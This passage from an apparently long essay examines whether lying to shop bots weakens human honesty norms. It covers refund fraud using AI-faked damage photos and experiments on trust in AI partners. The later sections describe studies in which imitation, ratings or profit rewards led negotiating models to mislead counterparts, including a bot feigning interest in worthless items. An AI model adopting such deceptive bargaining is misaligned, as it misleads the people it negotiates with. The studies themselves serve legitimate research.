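Dishonesty with the die spread to the dots task, where the effect was about 96 percent as large as on the die task itself. The effect on the lights task was about 30 percent as large and was not statistically significant. People therefore seem to pool situations that they consider similar. If people gave machine dealings a weight of 0.96 in the model, honesty between people would start to fall when machines made up about 26 percent of dealings. With a weight of 0.30, it would start to fall at about 53 percent. The experiment did not measure such weights, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the threshold depends on similarity.

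The researchers found the same pattern in a workplace. They hired people to catalog library books and had some of them first extract figures from newspaper articles about celebrities who had evaded taxes. These workers were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely than the others to steal a pen from the desk, but they cataloged just as many books. In a survey, people had rated the norm against evading taxes as closer to the norm against stealing at work than to the norm of working hard.

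Inventing a rival's price for a shop's bot is more like the dots task than the lights task in one respect: telling a bot what a rival charges requires a truthful report, as the dots and die tasks both did. On that basis, lies told to bots should spread fairly easily to dealings with people. But participants in all three tasks entered their answers on a computer, so the tasks didn't test whether dishonesty spreads from a machine to a human listener. People may consider the difference between a machine and a human listener more important than the one between dice and dots. A short survey could test this by asking people how different they consider the rule against inventing prices for a bot and the rule against inventing them for a salesperson.

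Goerg and colleagues also found that participants who had seen a false report broke more rules in both the die task and the more distant lights task if they reported the die themselves before doing the lights task. If a computer reported the die for them, they did not break more rules in the lights task. This matters for haggling because anyone who reads about lying to a shop's bot can try it. Trying it might make them less honest with other people, even if only reading about it might not.

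### Machines in place of clerks

A shopper who weighs avocados as onions at a supermarket self-checkout enters false information into a machine for gain, much like the mattress buyer. Self-checkouts were common long before haggling bots, so they could show whether dishonesty toward machines eventually weakens honesty norms between people.

To test whether people pool the two kinds of dealing, researchers could compare towns where shops installed self-checkouts early with similar towns where they came later, and look at dishonesty in places without such machines. If theft from staffed shops or false insurance claims rose soon after the machines arrived, that would be evidence of pooling. Losses at the machines would not be enough, because honest customers sometimes scan items wrongly and thieves may choose the machine, as people more likely to cheat did in Zurich. Even if the machines did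 make customers steal more, that would support the first premise but not the fourth.

Gulino and Masera, whose 2023 study Goerg and colleagues discuss, found that local corruption scandals made supermarket customers more likely to steal. Their finding supports pooling across different settings, since corruption in public office and shoplifting have little in common. But the scandals involved public officials and were known throughout the town, whereas a customer who mislabels avocados is unlikely to be reported in the local news.

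### Groups that include bots

In some settings people can't avoid pooling, because they see only a total. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied 236 people in groups of three humans and one bot, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, each member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among all four. Members saw the group's total but not individual contributions.

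People gave almost the same amount whether or not they thought one member was an AI. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 5. In both kinds of group, people gave more after rounds in which the others had given more. Labeling a member as an AI also made no detectable difference to what people considered appropriate, what they thought others expected of them, or how often they cooperated with another group member afterward. The researchers call this "normative equivalence", meaning that people followed the same norms whether or not an AI was in the group.

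They also describe the equivalence as limited, because people couldn't tell what the AI had done and humans were in the majority. Even a bot that gave nothing every round did not significantly reduce what the others gave, perhaps because the contributions of two other people hid its behavior. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would copy an AI they could see behaving badly. It also measured cooperation and gave nobody an opportunity to lie.

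How people judge others' honesty depends partly on what they can see. If a marketplace announces that a tenth of all refund claims are false, without separating claims made to bots from claims made to staff, its users have to judge the two together, whatever they think of lying to machines. Separate figures would at least let them judge each on its own.

In another recent experiment, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether bots can start a chain of good behavior on the discussion site Reddit. They gave symbolic awards to people who had written posts or comments there. The awards came from either an account that looked human or an obvious bot. Each award praised the writer's logic, empathy or morality, or said that the writer had won a lottery. The study covered 2,442 posts and comments, some of which received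 no award.

The awards did not make recipients more active, and there was little sign that they affected other users. People who won a bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than people who received nothing. This difference may be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons and did not adjust for them.

These findings suggest that a bot's gesture may not spread far, but they are weak evidence about dishonesty. The awards were good examples, and in most of the experiments on norms, good examples had less influence than bad ones. The worry about haggling also concerns what people learn from other people who lie to bots, not from the bots themselves.

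### Norms that stay in one place

Poker players have bluffed for generations without making lying acceptable elsewhere. Bicchieri's account helps explain how a norm can remain specific to its setting. People learn norms from repeated experience of situations they come to regard as typical, and apply them automatically to similar cases. They learn, for example, to accept gifts but not bribes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* says that empirical expectations concern how people behave in "the relevant class of situations". Poker games and used-car sales are in different classes, so players learn nothing from a bluff about whether people are honest when they sell cars.

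A bluff in poker breaks no honesty norm. If people came to see haggling with bots the same way, even a large increase in false statements to bots would not lower anyone's expectations of honesty between people. People seem more likely to take this view of bluffs about their price limit than of invented rival prices or false refund claims.

Society-wide norms of honesty also seem to survive a good deal of cheating in small groups. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* describes experiments in which pairs of people claimed to have rolled doubles in half of all rounds, when chance would produce them in a sixth. The article notes that such cheating coexists with broader honesty norms that seem hard to shift.

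But poker stays separate partly because everyone knows when they are playing. A customer in a shop's chat window may not know whether a bot or an employee is answering, and an employee may take over halfway through. An AI agent asking for a refund may be passing on its principal's false claim to a human seller. When people can't tell which situation they are in, they will find it harder to keep a separate rule for each.

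Clear labels on bots would help people keep their dealings with bots separate from their dealings with other people, but in Zurich people also lied more when they knew they were reporting to a machine. A label could therefore protect honesty between people while increasing the number of lies told to shops. In the threshold model, those extra lies would not harm the norm if the label made people judge the two kinds of dealings separately, but they would weaken it further if people kept judging them together.

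## Effects on trust between buyers, sellers and strangers

Lying to AI agents could affect any one of three kinds of trust without affecting the others. The first is belief in a particular claim, such as a customer's message that a lamp arrived broken. The second is willingness to deal with strangers, which the shop needed to ship the lamp to a buyer it didn't know. The third is a general opinion about how honest most people are.

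Belief in a particular claim depends mostly on the evidence for it, so a shop can stop relying on photographs of damage without thinking any worse of its customers. Readiness to deal with a stranger is willingness to take a risk before knowing how that person will behave. Economists measure it by letting people hand money to someone who may not return it. General trust is the view that most people can be trusted, which researchers ask about directly in surveys. The evidence on AI agents mostly concerns belief in claims and readiness to deal with strangers. Detecting a change in general trust would take years of surveys, and AI bargaining would be only one of many possible causes.

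### How false refund claims cost honest customers

Suppose a shop refunds 40 dollars on a customer's word. Checking a claim costs 6 dollars and, for simplicity, catches every lie. If a share *q* of claims is false, a check saves the shop 40*q* dollars on average, so checking saves more than it costs when *q* is above 6/40, or 15 percent. The table compares two invented values of *q*.

| Per 100 claims | 8% false | 23% false |
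|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 92 | 77 |
| Loss from paying without checking | 320 dollars | 920 dollars |
| Cost of checking every claim | 600 dollars | 600 dollars |
| Cheaper policy | Pay everyone | Check everyone |
| Honest customers who wait for a check | 0 | 77 |

The shop loses less by believing everybody when 8 percent of claims are false. When 23 percent are false, it checks all 100 claims, and 462 of the 600 dollars it spends goes to checking the 77 honest people, who have to send proof and wait for their money.

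These shares resemble the Zurich cheating rates for callers and form users, but those rates count lies as a share of losing tosses, not of all reports. For refunds, 23 percent of claims can be false even if far fewer than 23 percent of customers lie. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 parcels arrive damaged and all 500 customers claim. If 43 of the other 9,500 customers also claim, 8 percent of claims are false. If 149 of them do, the figure is 23 percent. The shop would therefore start checking everyone if the share of these customers who lie rose from about 0.5 to 1.6 percent.

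Customers who never claim a refund may pay too, because the shop can add the cost of false claims and checks to its prices. That cost rises from about 17 to 39 cents per order.

If the checks always worked, most liars would presumably give up. The share of false claims would then drop below 15 percent, and checking would look like a waste of money. But the liars might return if the shop stopped checking, so it may have to keep checking some honest people to deter those who would otherwise lie.

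Real checks also make mistakes. If this one wrongly rejected 5 percent of honest claims, about four of the 77 honest customers would lose 40 dollars each. The shop would keep that money, so it would have little reason to improve the check unless those customers complained or shopped elsewhere.

### Refund fraud and faked photographs

Large American retailers estimated that 9 percent of their returns in 2025 were fraudulent, according to the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). The estimate comes from a survey of 358 people who work in e-commerce and covers fraud such as returning an empty box or a counterfeit. It can only be approximate, since retailers don't know about the fraud they miss. Happy Returns also has a commercial interest because it sells a returns service that it says helps prevent fraud.

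A second survey covered 2,006 shoppers who had returned an online purchase in the previous year. Eighteen percent admitted to returning an empty box, and 45 percent thought it was sometimes acceptable to bend the truth when making a return. About two thirds of those aged 18 to 30 thought so. One table in the report describes the 45 percent as people who admit to bending the truth, but the question was only about whether it is acceptable.

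The estimate of 9 percent is below the 15 percent at which checking pays in the example, yet 85 percent of the retailers use AI or machine learning to look for return fraud. Using these tools makes sense if an automated check costs much less than 6 dollars. If a check costs 60 cents, checking a 40-dollar refund pays once 1.5 percent of claims are false. As checks get cheaper, shops will have reason to check honest customers even where lying is rare. The tools are not especially reliable, though. Forty-five percent of retailers called them effective, and 40 percent said the results were mixed.

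Asking for a photograph used to be an easy way to check a claim of damage, but AI image tools have made it less useful. In *China consumers use AI to alter product photos, claim refunds for goods*, Lu reports that several shop owners said they had received AI-generated photos of damaged goods around China's Double 11 shopping festival in November 2025. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Damage Claims Trigger Retail Crackdown on Return Fraud* describes the same tactic spreading fast enough in American retail to prompt a wide response from merchants and delivery companies.

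*AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, recounts a dispute described by a clothes seller named Li Ran. A buyer had complained about the size of a garment, and Li agreed to a refund if the buyer cut it up. The buyer's photo showed suspiciously regular cuts, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. When Li pointed this out, the buyer withdrew the claim but made it again the next day. The platform paid the refund despite Li's objection. In a more serious case, a court in Hunan province convicted a man of fraud for using AI to make durians and other expensive fruit look rotten. He had obtained more than 100 refunds, on goods worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the fruit.

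Faked photos can increase the number of false claims and also make good checks more expensive. If the check in the example cost 12 dollars instead of 6, it would save money only if more than 30 percent of claims were false. A shop where 23 percent were false would lose less by paying every claim, at a loss of 920 dollars per 100 claims. Chinese sellers often accept such losses on cheap orders because fighting a claim takes too much time, according to 快科技's *AI造假骗单坑哭无数商家 微信警告：后果比你想得严重* (2026). One seller who did fight a claim drove more than 1,600 kilometers round trip to the buyer's area and found the packaging from durians that the buyer had reported as spoiled but had eaten. The platform had automatically refunded the buyer. According to the article, the Chinese messaging service WeChat has warned that such fraud will probably lead to higher prices for shoppers in general.

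None of this shows that honesty norms have changed. A person no less honest than before may commit a fraud that used to be too much trouble, now that software can produce the evidence in seconds. A few people can also be responsible for many claims, as in the Hunan case. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* (2026) cites a 15 percent rise in returns abuse over six months, based on figures from Forter, a company that sells fraud prevention. Forter had also recently stopped an organized ring that used faked photos in an 800,000-dollar fraud. A few such rings, rather than ordinary shoppers, could cause a rise in abuse.

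Return fraud also existed long before these tools. Fortune (2015) reported that American retailers expected it to cost them 2.2 billion dollars that holiday season, 15 percent more than the year before. But shoplifting in the United States fell 12.4 percent in 2025, as O'Bannon reported in *Retail Theft Evolves as Shoplifting Declines but Fraud Schemes Evolve* (2026). That does not look like a general decline in honesty, though better security might explain the fall, or some thieves might have switched to fraud.

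The shoppers' answers about bending the truth are more relevant to norms, but a single survey can't show a change. Repeating the question every year would help, especially alongside questions about what shoppers think others do and approve of. The survey would also need to separate claims made to a bot from those made to staff, because the fraud figures combine the two.

### Checks, records and human staff

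In 肖's article, the law professor Wu Shenkuo recommends that platforms let software handle small, ordinary claims. Staff would review large orders, new accounts and people who often ask for refunds, using evidence such as packing videos and courier records.

In the example, checking only the riskier claims could be better for both the shop and its honest customers. Suppose that 80 of every 100 claims come from established customers and 10 percent of these are false, while the other 20 come from new accounts or frequent claimants and 75 percent of these are false. Overall, 23 percent are still false. Checking only the 20 riskier claims costs 120 dollars and stops 15 false ones. The shop loses another 320 dollars on the eight it misses, so its total cost is 440 dollars, compared with 600 for checking everyone. Only five honest customers have to wait instead of 77, though those five may be checked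 only because they recently opened an account.

Cruder sorting harms more people. After the Hunan fraud, platforms temporarily treated the man's entire county as high-risk, according to 0dev's web page *Chinese Man Sentenced for Using AI-Generated Rotten Fruit Images for E-Commerce Fraud*. The Workers' Daily article does not mention this. If this is correct, people who had never met him had trouble shopping online because of where they lived.

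Shops can also tell customers how they check claims, since Protte and Mir Djawadi found that people cheated more with machine auditors than with human ones only when the rules were ambiguous.

Reputation records give people a reason to be honest even when nobody checks a particular claim, as long as the record stays with them. Wang Jialin, a lawyer in 肖's article, says banned buyers can return with a different account, and 0dev mentions that the Hunan man used 75 phones. Reputation can also discourage sellers from challenging false claims. Li worried that refusing a refund would bring bad reviews and make the shop less visible. Platforms could balance this by showing sellers how many of a buyer's claims had been rejected, but then one mistaken rejection could lead other shops to distrust an honest buyer.

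Shops could also have customers make their claims to a person. Given the choice, many dishonest customers would probably pick the bot, as dishonest people in Zurich picked the form, so a shop might require a call for large refunds. Access to a person would also help honest people when an automated decision is wrong. Wang says sellers who appeal often get scripted replies and mechanical reviews, with no effective way to reach a person.

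Many retailers have turned to fees instead. In the 2025 survey, 72 percent had begun charging for at least one return method in the past year. Retailers that charged cited shipping and processing costs more often than fraud, which 29 percent ranked first or second among their reasons. Honest and dishonest customers both pay the fees, and it is unclear whether fees reduce fraud. After introducing them, 42 percent of retailers reported less fraud and 44 percent reported more.

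### When an AI decides for the other person

Unlike a shop that can check a claim about a parcel, strangers often have to rely on each other without any way of checking. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested how people behave when an AI makes a stranger's decisions. Their 2,905 participants, recruited online in Britain, played five games for money in pairs. One player in each pair had support from an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. That player was a real person whose earnings depended on the result, whatever ChatGPT decided.

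In some groups, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over. In others, the supported player could choose to delegate. Partners in these groups made two decisions in each situation, one for if a human was deciding and one for if ChatGPT was. In the remaining groups, players could delegate secretly, so their partners made only one decision, without knowing whether they faced a human or ChatGPT.

To measure trust, the researchers gave two players 5 units each and let one of them send 2 to the other. They tripled the amount sent, and the receiver could return anything from 0 to all 6 units. The table gives the results for this game and the others when people knew who was deciding.

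| Participant's decision | Other person decides | ChatGPT decides for them |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Average returned after receiving money, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates when cooperation is best if both do it | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular answer when both gain by matching | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer when dividing 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

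All of these differences were statistically significant, and people who had used ChatGPT before reacted much the same way. The lower offers resemble those made to players labeled as AI in the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues. Having ChatGPT imitate the person it was acting for, based on their answers to seven personality questions, did not help.

Some of this distrust was reasonable, because ChatGPT tended to return little in the trust game. But it always cooperated in the game where both players do best by cooperating. Two cooperating players earned 8 units each, while a participant who refused to cooperate with ChatGPT earned 5 and left the person it was playing for with 1. If sellers reacted the same way to shopping agents, buyers could get worse deals for using one, even if the agent was honest.

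When people did not know whether ChatGPT was making their partner's decisions, they behaved much as they did toward a human, even though they expected others to delegate. Apparently people give an unknown partner the benefit of the doubt. When players could delegate in secret, they handed over 41 percent of their decisions to ChatGPT.

However, the way the researchers asked for decisions may have widened the gap. People who make one decision for a human and another for an AI may feel that the two should differ, whereas those in the secret groups made only one. The games also gave no feedback, so participants couldn't learn what ChatGPT was like. Players couldn't send each other messages either, so the results concern people's readiness to deal with a stranger, not whether they believe what an agent tells them.

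### Choosing between human and AI partners

People can change their minds about AI partners when they see how those partners behave. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 975 people played a game in which some of them, the selectors, repeatedly chose whom to trust. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned as many as they liked. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question. In most groups, half of the candidates were bots built on GPT-4o. Selectors met different combinations of candidates each time and could not track individuals, so they could learn only what candidates were like in general.

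Human candidates often promised more than they returned, particularly in later rounds, while the bots kept their promises. When nobody told the selectors which candidates were bots, humans returned an average of 11.4 points and bots 19.1. Yet selectors expected almost the same from both, 12.8 from the humans and 13.7 from the bots, and chose them about equally often. They could have done better by picking the candidate who wrote the longer reply, usually a bot.

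Selectors had pooled the two kinds of candidate, much as people in the threshold model pool their dealings with machines and with each other. The machines behaved better than the people here, so pooling led selectors to expect too much of the humans. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by the same team, gives figures for individual rounds. In the first round, selectors expected 11.8 points from human candidates, who returned 12.9. By the last round, selectors expected 13.7 points but the humans returned 9.7, less than the 10 points a selector could have kept.

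This undeserved trust did not last in longer games. In groups that played 18 rounds without disclosure, selectors chose humans less often in the second half and more often kept their points instead. Selectors who had predicted returns badly were more likely to stop investing. Unidentified bots that behave well might therefore make people expect more of other humans for a while, and then leave some people unwilling to deal with anyone.

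Disclosure had a different effect. In groups where an icon identified each bot, selectors chose humans 53 percent of the time and bots 36 percent in the first two rounds. They did not expect the bots to return less, so they seem to have simply preferred people. In the second half of the ten-round game, they chose bots 54 percent of the time and humans 39 percent. They had also learned to believe the bots' promises and discount the humans' promises.

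Honest agents could draw business away from people without making anyone unduly suspicious of people. With disclosure, selectors estimated the human candidates' returns about correctly, and they dealt with humans less because the agents were a better option. The human candidates did not become more generous or reliable in response. They returned less as the ten-round game went on, perhaps because a candidate who returned more would improve the reputation of humans in general but bear the whole cost. Individual ratings, which the experiment did not include, might have given them a reason to compete.

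A shop's bot is unlikely to be as generous as the bots in this experiment, which returned 19 of 30 points. Those bots weren't acting for anyone, so nobody lost anything when they gave points away, but a shop would soon replace a bot that gave away most of its profit. Keeping promises usually costs a seller less than being generous, but the bots did both, and the experiment can't show which one attracted people. A bot that bargained hard but always told the truth might attract fewer customers than these bots did.

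Commercial agents may not be honest either. The shopping models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested often misled the other side about their limits. If buyers can't tell such agents from human sellers, they may blame people for the agents' conduct, just as the selectors gave people credit for the bots' good behavior. Buyers may also mistake a dishonest human seller for a machine and think no worse of people afterward. In the groups with no bots, 55 percent of participants believed that at least one player was a bot.

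## Training AI on dishonest exchanges

When a shopper invents a rival's price and the shop's bot lowers its price in response, the shop has a transcript in which lying worked. The part of the fifth premise about AI systems requires only some way for such conversations to enter a system's training. It doesn't depend on carry-over or norm erosion.

### From a chat log to a trained model

The company that runs the agent stores the conversation. It then discards some records because the user has refused permission or because the text is useless or sensitive. Developers can train a model to imitate the rest by making the recorded text more probable. They can also use ratings to make replies that users liked more probable and replies that users disliked less probable. A third method, reinforcement learning, needs no human records. Developers let the model bargain, score each deal, and strengthen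 whatever led to good scores.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations in its consumer services, including ChatGPT, unless the user opts out. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or down on a reply, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has similar terms for Claude, but the company asks users for permission to train on ordinary chats. It may also train on conversations that users have rated, which it stores for up to five years. By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on what businesses send through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

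A haggling bot built on such an API would normally come under the business terms, so a shopper's lie to it should not reach the model's developer. The shop still has the transcript and can train its own system on it. A lie told through a shopper's own agent is more likely to reach the developer, because someone who asks ChatGPT to haggle using a made-up price leaves that instruction in a consumer chat.

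To protect privacy, OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it removes or obscures sensitive data. These filters can remove a customer's name from a conversation and still leave in an invented price.

Even unsorted conversations can be useful for training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, without any ratings or labels. The models became better at following instructions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) recommends that models learn continually from their users while in service. Developers can therefore train models on user conversations, but neither paper shows how lies in those conversations would affect the models.

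### Copying what people wrote

A model trained to imitate people learns to say what they would say, whether or not it is true. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) used imitation to build some of the first bots that negotiated in ordinary language. They paid pairs of people to divide books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each person, but neither knew how the other valued them. A model then learned from 5,808 of these conversations to write what a negotiator would say next. When it bargained with a copy of itself, 76 percent of its messages matched sentences in the human conversations word for word.

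Lewis and colleagues describe the people in those conversations as generally honest, so the model assigned deceptive messages a low probability. If many of the people had lied, the model would presumably have copied their lies too, since it copied everything else so closely.

What a model learns also depends on whose messages it is trained to write. A shopping agent trained to write customers' messages could learn to make up competitors' prices. A shop's bot trained to write only the shop's replies would learn how to answer such claims, and if earlier bots usually gave in, it would learn to give in too.

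Training a model on bad examples in one subject can affect its behavior in others. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary training data and then tested whether models under pressure contradicted what they had said when asked plainly. When 1 percent of the data was bad, one small model's honesty score fell by 25 percent and another's by 8 percent. Larger shares of bad data barely changed scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests would not notice the problem. However, a false claim about a mattress is much milder than wrong medical advice, and training on such claims may not affect behavior in other subjects in the same way.

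### Ratings from customers who got away with it

Suppose 100 customers tell a bot they have found a lower price elsewhere, and the bot can either accept every claim or ask for a link. If it accepts every claim, 90 percent of the customers click thumbs up. If it asks for a link, 70 percent of the honest customers and 10 percent of the liars click thumbs up.

| Liars among 100 customers | Thumbs up if the bot believes everyone | Thumbs up if it asks for a link |
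|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 |
| 23 | 90 | 56 |

With these invented figures, the credulous bot gets better ratings even when nobody lies, because honest customers also dislike being checked. When some customers lie, its lead grows from 20 thumbs-up to 34. A developer who trained the bot on ratings alone would teach it to give in to false claims.

Hu and colleagues ran the closest test of this route, although it involved therapy, not bargaining. They had one language model play a therapist and another play its clients, some of whom wanted approval for harmful plans, such as an alcoholic who wanted to start drinking again. The simulated clients rated the therapist, and the researchers trained it on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations. They then measured how often it gave deceptive answers on a separate test.

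| Share of clients with harmful wishes | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that having 10 percent of clients who want bad advice is enough to make a model more dishonest. But judging by the percentages, the test had only about 180 scored answers, so the rise in deceptive answers from 27.9 to 30.5 percent amounts to about four more answers. The rate is also lower with 20 percent of such clients than with 10 percent. The overall trend is more convincing than any single step, and a second test also showed declines in honesty. However, the clients did not lie to get the bad advice they wanted, so it is still an inference that customers' lies would make a model dishonest.

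Ratings can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models work for simulated customers each day and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In a customer-service task, customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had done what they asked. A separate model read their reactions correctly, yet 80 percent of the attempts it chose for training were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. In a shopping task, models trained on a larger share of failures performed worse after two weeks.

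### Rewarding the agent for good deals

Lewis and colleagues then trained their bot to score points by having it practice against a fixed copy of the imitation model and reinforcing whatever earned a high score. They also had it plan ahead by drafting ten possible messages, simulating how the conversation might continue after each, and sending the one with the best average result.

In one conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot and everything else was worth nothing. It first asked for the hats and four books. When the human objected, it gave up the worthless books, kept the hats and scored the maximum of 10 points. The researchers found many cases like this. They had not programmed the tactic, and the people whose conversations the bot had learned from were mostly honest, so the researchers attribute the tactic to the bot's pursuit of points.

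Asking for the books was misleading but contained no false statement. The researchers also give examples without reporting how often this happened, and a bot that asks for too much will sometimes ask for things it doesn't need. With real people, the hard-bargaining bot scored about the same as the bot that merely imitated, averaging 4.6 points to the imitator's 4.7 when failed deals counted as zero. It reached a deal in only 57 percent of its conversations, compared with 77 percent for the imitator.

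In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured the honesty of current models and also tested what happens when a modern language model is trained to make a profit. A buyer and a seller bargain over an item such as a kilogram of rice. In each round, both simultaneously send a message and a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If they run out of rounds, both get nothing. The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's reservation price or only the range it came from.

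GPT-5.2 then read each conversation, knowing both reservation prices, and rated honesty on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier. It also rated credulity, from 0 for an agent that ignores or questions everything it hears to 4 for one that trusts the other side even against its own interest. Before any training for profit, agents that knew only their own reservation price were slightly trusting of agents that knew both, with average credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69.

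For the training, the researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. The buyer's reward was its share of the available gains:

reward = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the buyer would pay up to 2 dollars and the seller would accept as little as 1 dollar, a price of 1.50 gives the buyer a reward of 0.5, and a price of 1.30 gives 0.7. Failing to agree gives no reward. The model bargained 16 times over each set of price limits. The software ranked the 16 results, then made the moves in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. A false claim that lowered the price by 20 cents therefore counted as much as a true one with the same effect.

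The researchers trained buyers and sellers separately against an untrained opponent, each with two versions of the learning algorithm, GRPO and CISPO. The trained side knew both limits. The table's price column shows how far the average price moved in that side's favor, as a share of the gap between the limits.

| Trained side | Algorithm | Price | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 45% | −0.35 |
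| Buyer | CISPO | 46% | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 35% | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 47% | −0.72 |

Honesty fell in every case, although it was not part of the reward. Untrained agents had scored about 2, which means they kept quiet without lying, so training moved agents toward misleading claims. Honesty also fell for goods costing up to $10,000, even though the training had used goods costing less than $10. Sellers trained with CISPO closed deals at an average price slightly above the most the buyer should have paid. Human buyers would presumably have walked away, as many did from the Facebook bot.

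After one model trained by playing both buyer and seller against itself, prices favored the seller and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In one condition, the two sides together captured 83 percent of the available gains, down from 90 percent before training.

It is less certain how much of the fall in honesty consists of lies. In one published example, an untrained seller and a trained one both opened with similar statements that they wanted a fair price for some salt, but the untrained seller asked for $5.50 and the trained one for $7.00. GPT-5.2, the judge, gave the untrained seller a 2 for honesty and the trained one a 0. The trained seller may have lied in the next round, since the paper prints only the first, but the judge may also have counted a greedy offer as dishonesty.

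The researchers checked the scores with a second AI judge, which ranked their experiments in almost the same order. One researcher also rated 20 conversations by hand, but matched GPT-5.2's score only 27 percent of the time and usually scored lower when they differed. The direction of the change therefore looks more reliable than its size.

When agents could exchange only prices, without messages, the advantage of the buyer trained with CISPO almost disappeared, which suggests that the advantage had come from its messages. The buyer trained with GRPO, however, got the same prices with or without messages in the condition it had trained for. The seller trained with CISPO still got high prices without messages, but in one condition the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63 to 2.5 percent.

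Although no human liar took part in this training, Qwen3-8B had already learned from human writing, which must include plenty of deceptive haggling, so the reward may have brought out tactics it had learned by imitation. The Facebook bot had learned only from its 5,808 mostly honest conversations, so it is the clearer example of deception arising from reward, though the evidence for it is less systematic.

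Training on sales can have a similar but smaller effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models write pitches for electronics, then trained them on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to as much as 2.6 percent for one model and from 0.9 to as much as 1.4 percent for the other. Real people chose the first model's new pitches over its old ones 56 percent of the time. The second model's sales hardly improved despite the extra misrepresentation.

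Negotiating models have become far more capable since 2017. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had taken a negotiation course. The same tests measured how often models lied, but only after training, so they can't show whether imitation, ratings or reward produced the lying.

### Whose behavior the records show

An AI system that learned about people from transcripts of them haggling with AI agents would overestimate how dishonest people are. People seem to lie more to machines, and in a Zurich study, those more inclined to cheat also preferred to report to a machine.

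To see how the two effects combine, suppose 1,000 customers ask a shop to match a rival's price. Of these, 800 never lie. The other 200 lie to staff 20 percent of the time and to a bot 60 percent of the time. Half of the honest customers and 150 of the others choose the bot.

| | Customers | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the bot | 550 | 90 | 16.4% |
| Chose staff | 450 | 10 | 2.2% |
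| If everyone used the bot | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% |
| If everyone dealt with staff | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |

The rate of false claims in the bot's records is 16 percent, four times what it would be if all 1,000 customers dealt with people. Talking to a machine accounts for the rise from 4 to 12 percent, and the customers' choice of channel accounts for the rest. A developer who knew what kinds of customers used the bot could reweight their records to bring the rate down to 12 percent. Getting it down to 4 percent would require records of dealings with people, which shops are less likely to have in writing if those dealings happen at a counter or by phone.

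The consent rules also affect which conversations are used for training, and it is hard to guess in which direction they skew the data. People planning to lie might not think about training at all, but if they turned it off or used the temporary chats that both companies exclude from it, the remaining records would overstate how honest users are.

### Learning to doubt honest customers

Suppose the shop trains a model on the bot's 550 transcripts and then uses it to review the claims customers made to staff. The model detects that some customers can't provide a link to the rival's offer. Say this is true of 30 percent of honest customers, perhaps because they saw the price in a local shop, and of 90 percent of liars.

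Among the bot's customers, 138 honest people and 81 liars have no link, so someone without one is honest 63 percent of the time. Among customers who dealt with staff, 132 honest people and 9 liars have no link, so someone without one is honest 94 percent of the time. If the shop refuses anyone the model considers less than 70 percent likely to be honest, it will turn away 132 honest customers who dealt with staff in order to stop 9 liars.

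Retraining could also make the error worse. A shop rarely learns whether a claim it refused was true. If it records every refusal as attempted fraud, the next model's training data will label the 132 honest customers as liars, which could lead that model to treat even more honest claims as fraudulent.

This mechanism is an inference from how such systems learn. *Used Car Salesbots?* has some related evidence. Sellers trained for profit became less credulous, by between 0.26 and 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But those sellers knew the buyer's true limit during training, so they never needed to find out whether buyers lied, and they probably learned to hold firm whatever the buyer wrote. Buyers trained for profit became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit, so this kind of training doesn't always make an agent suspicious.

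### Filtering and labeling false claims

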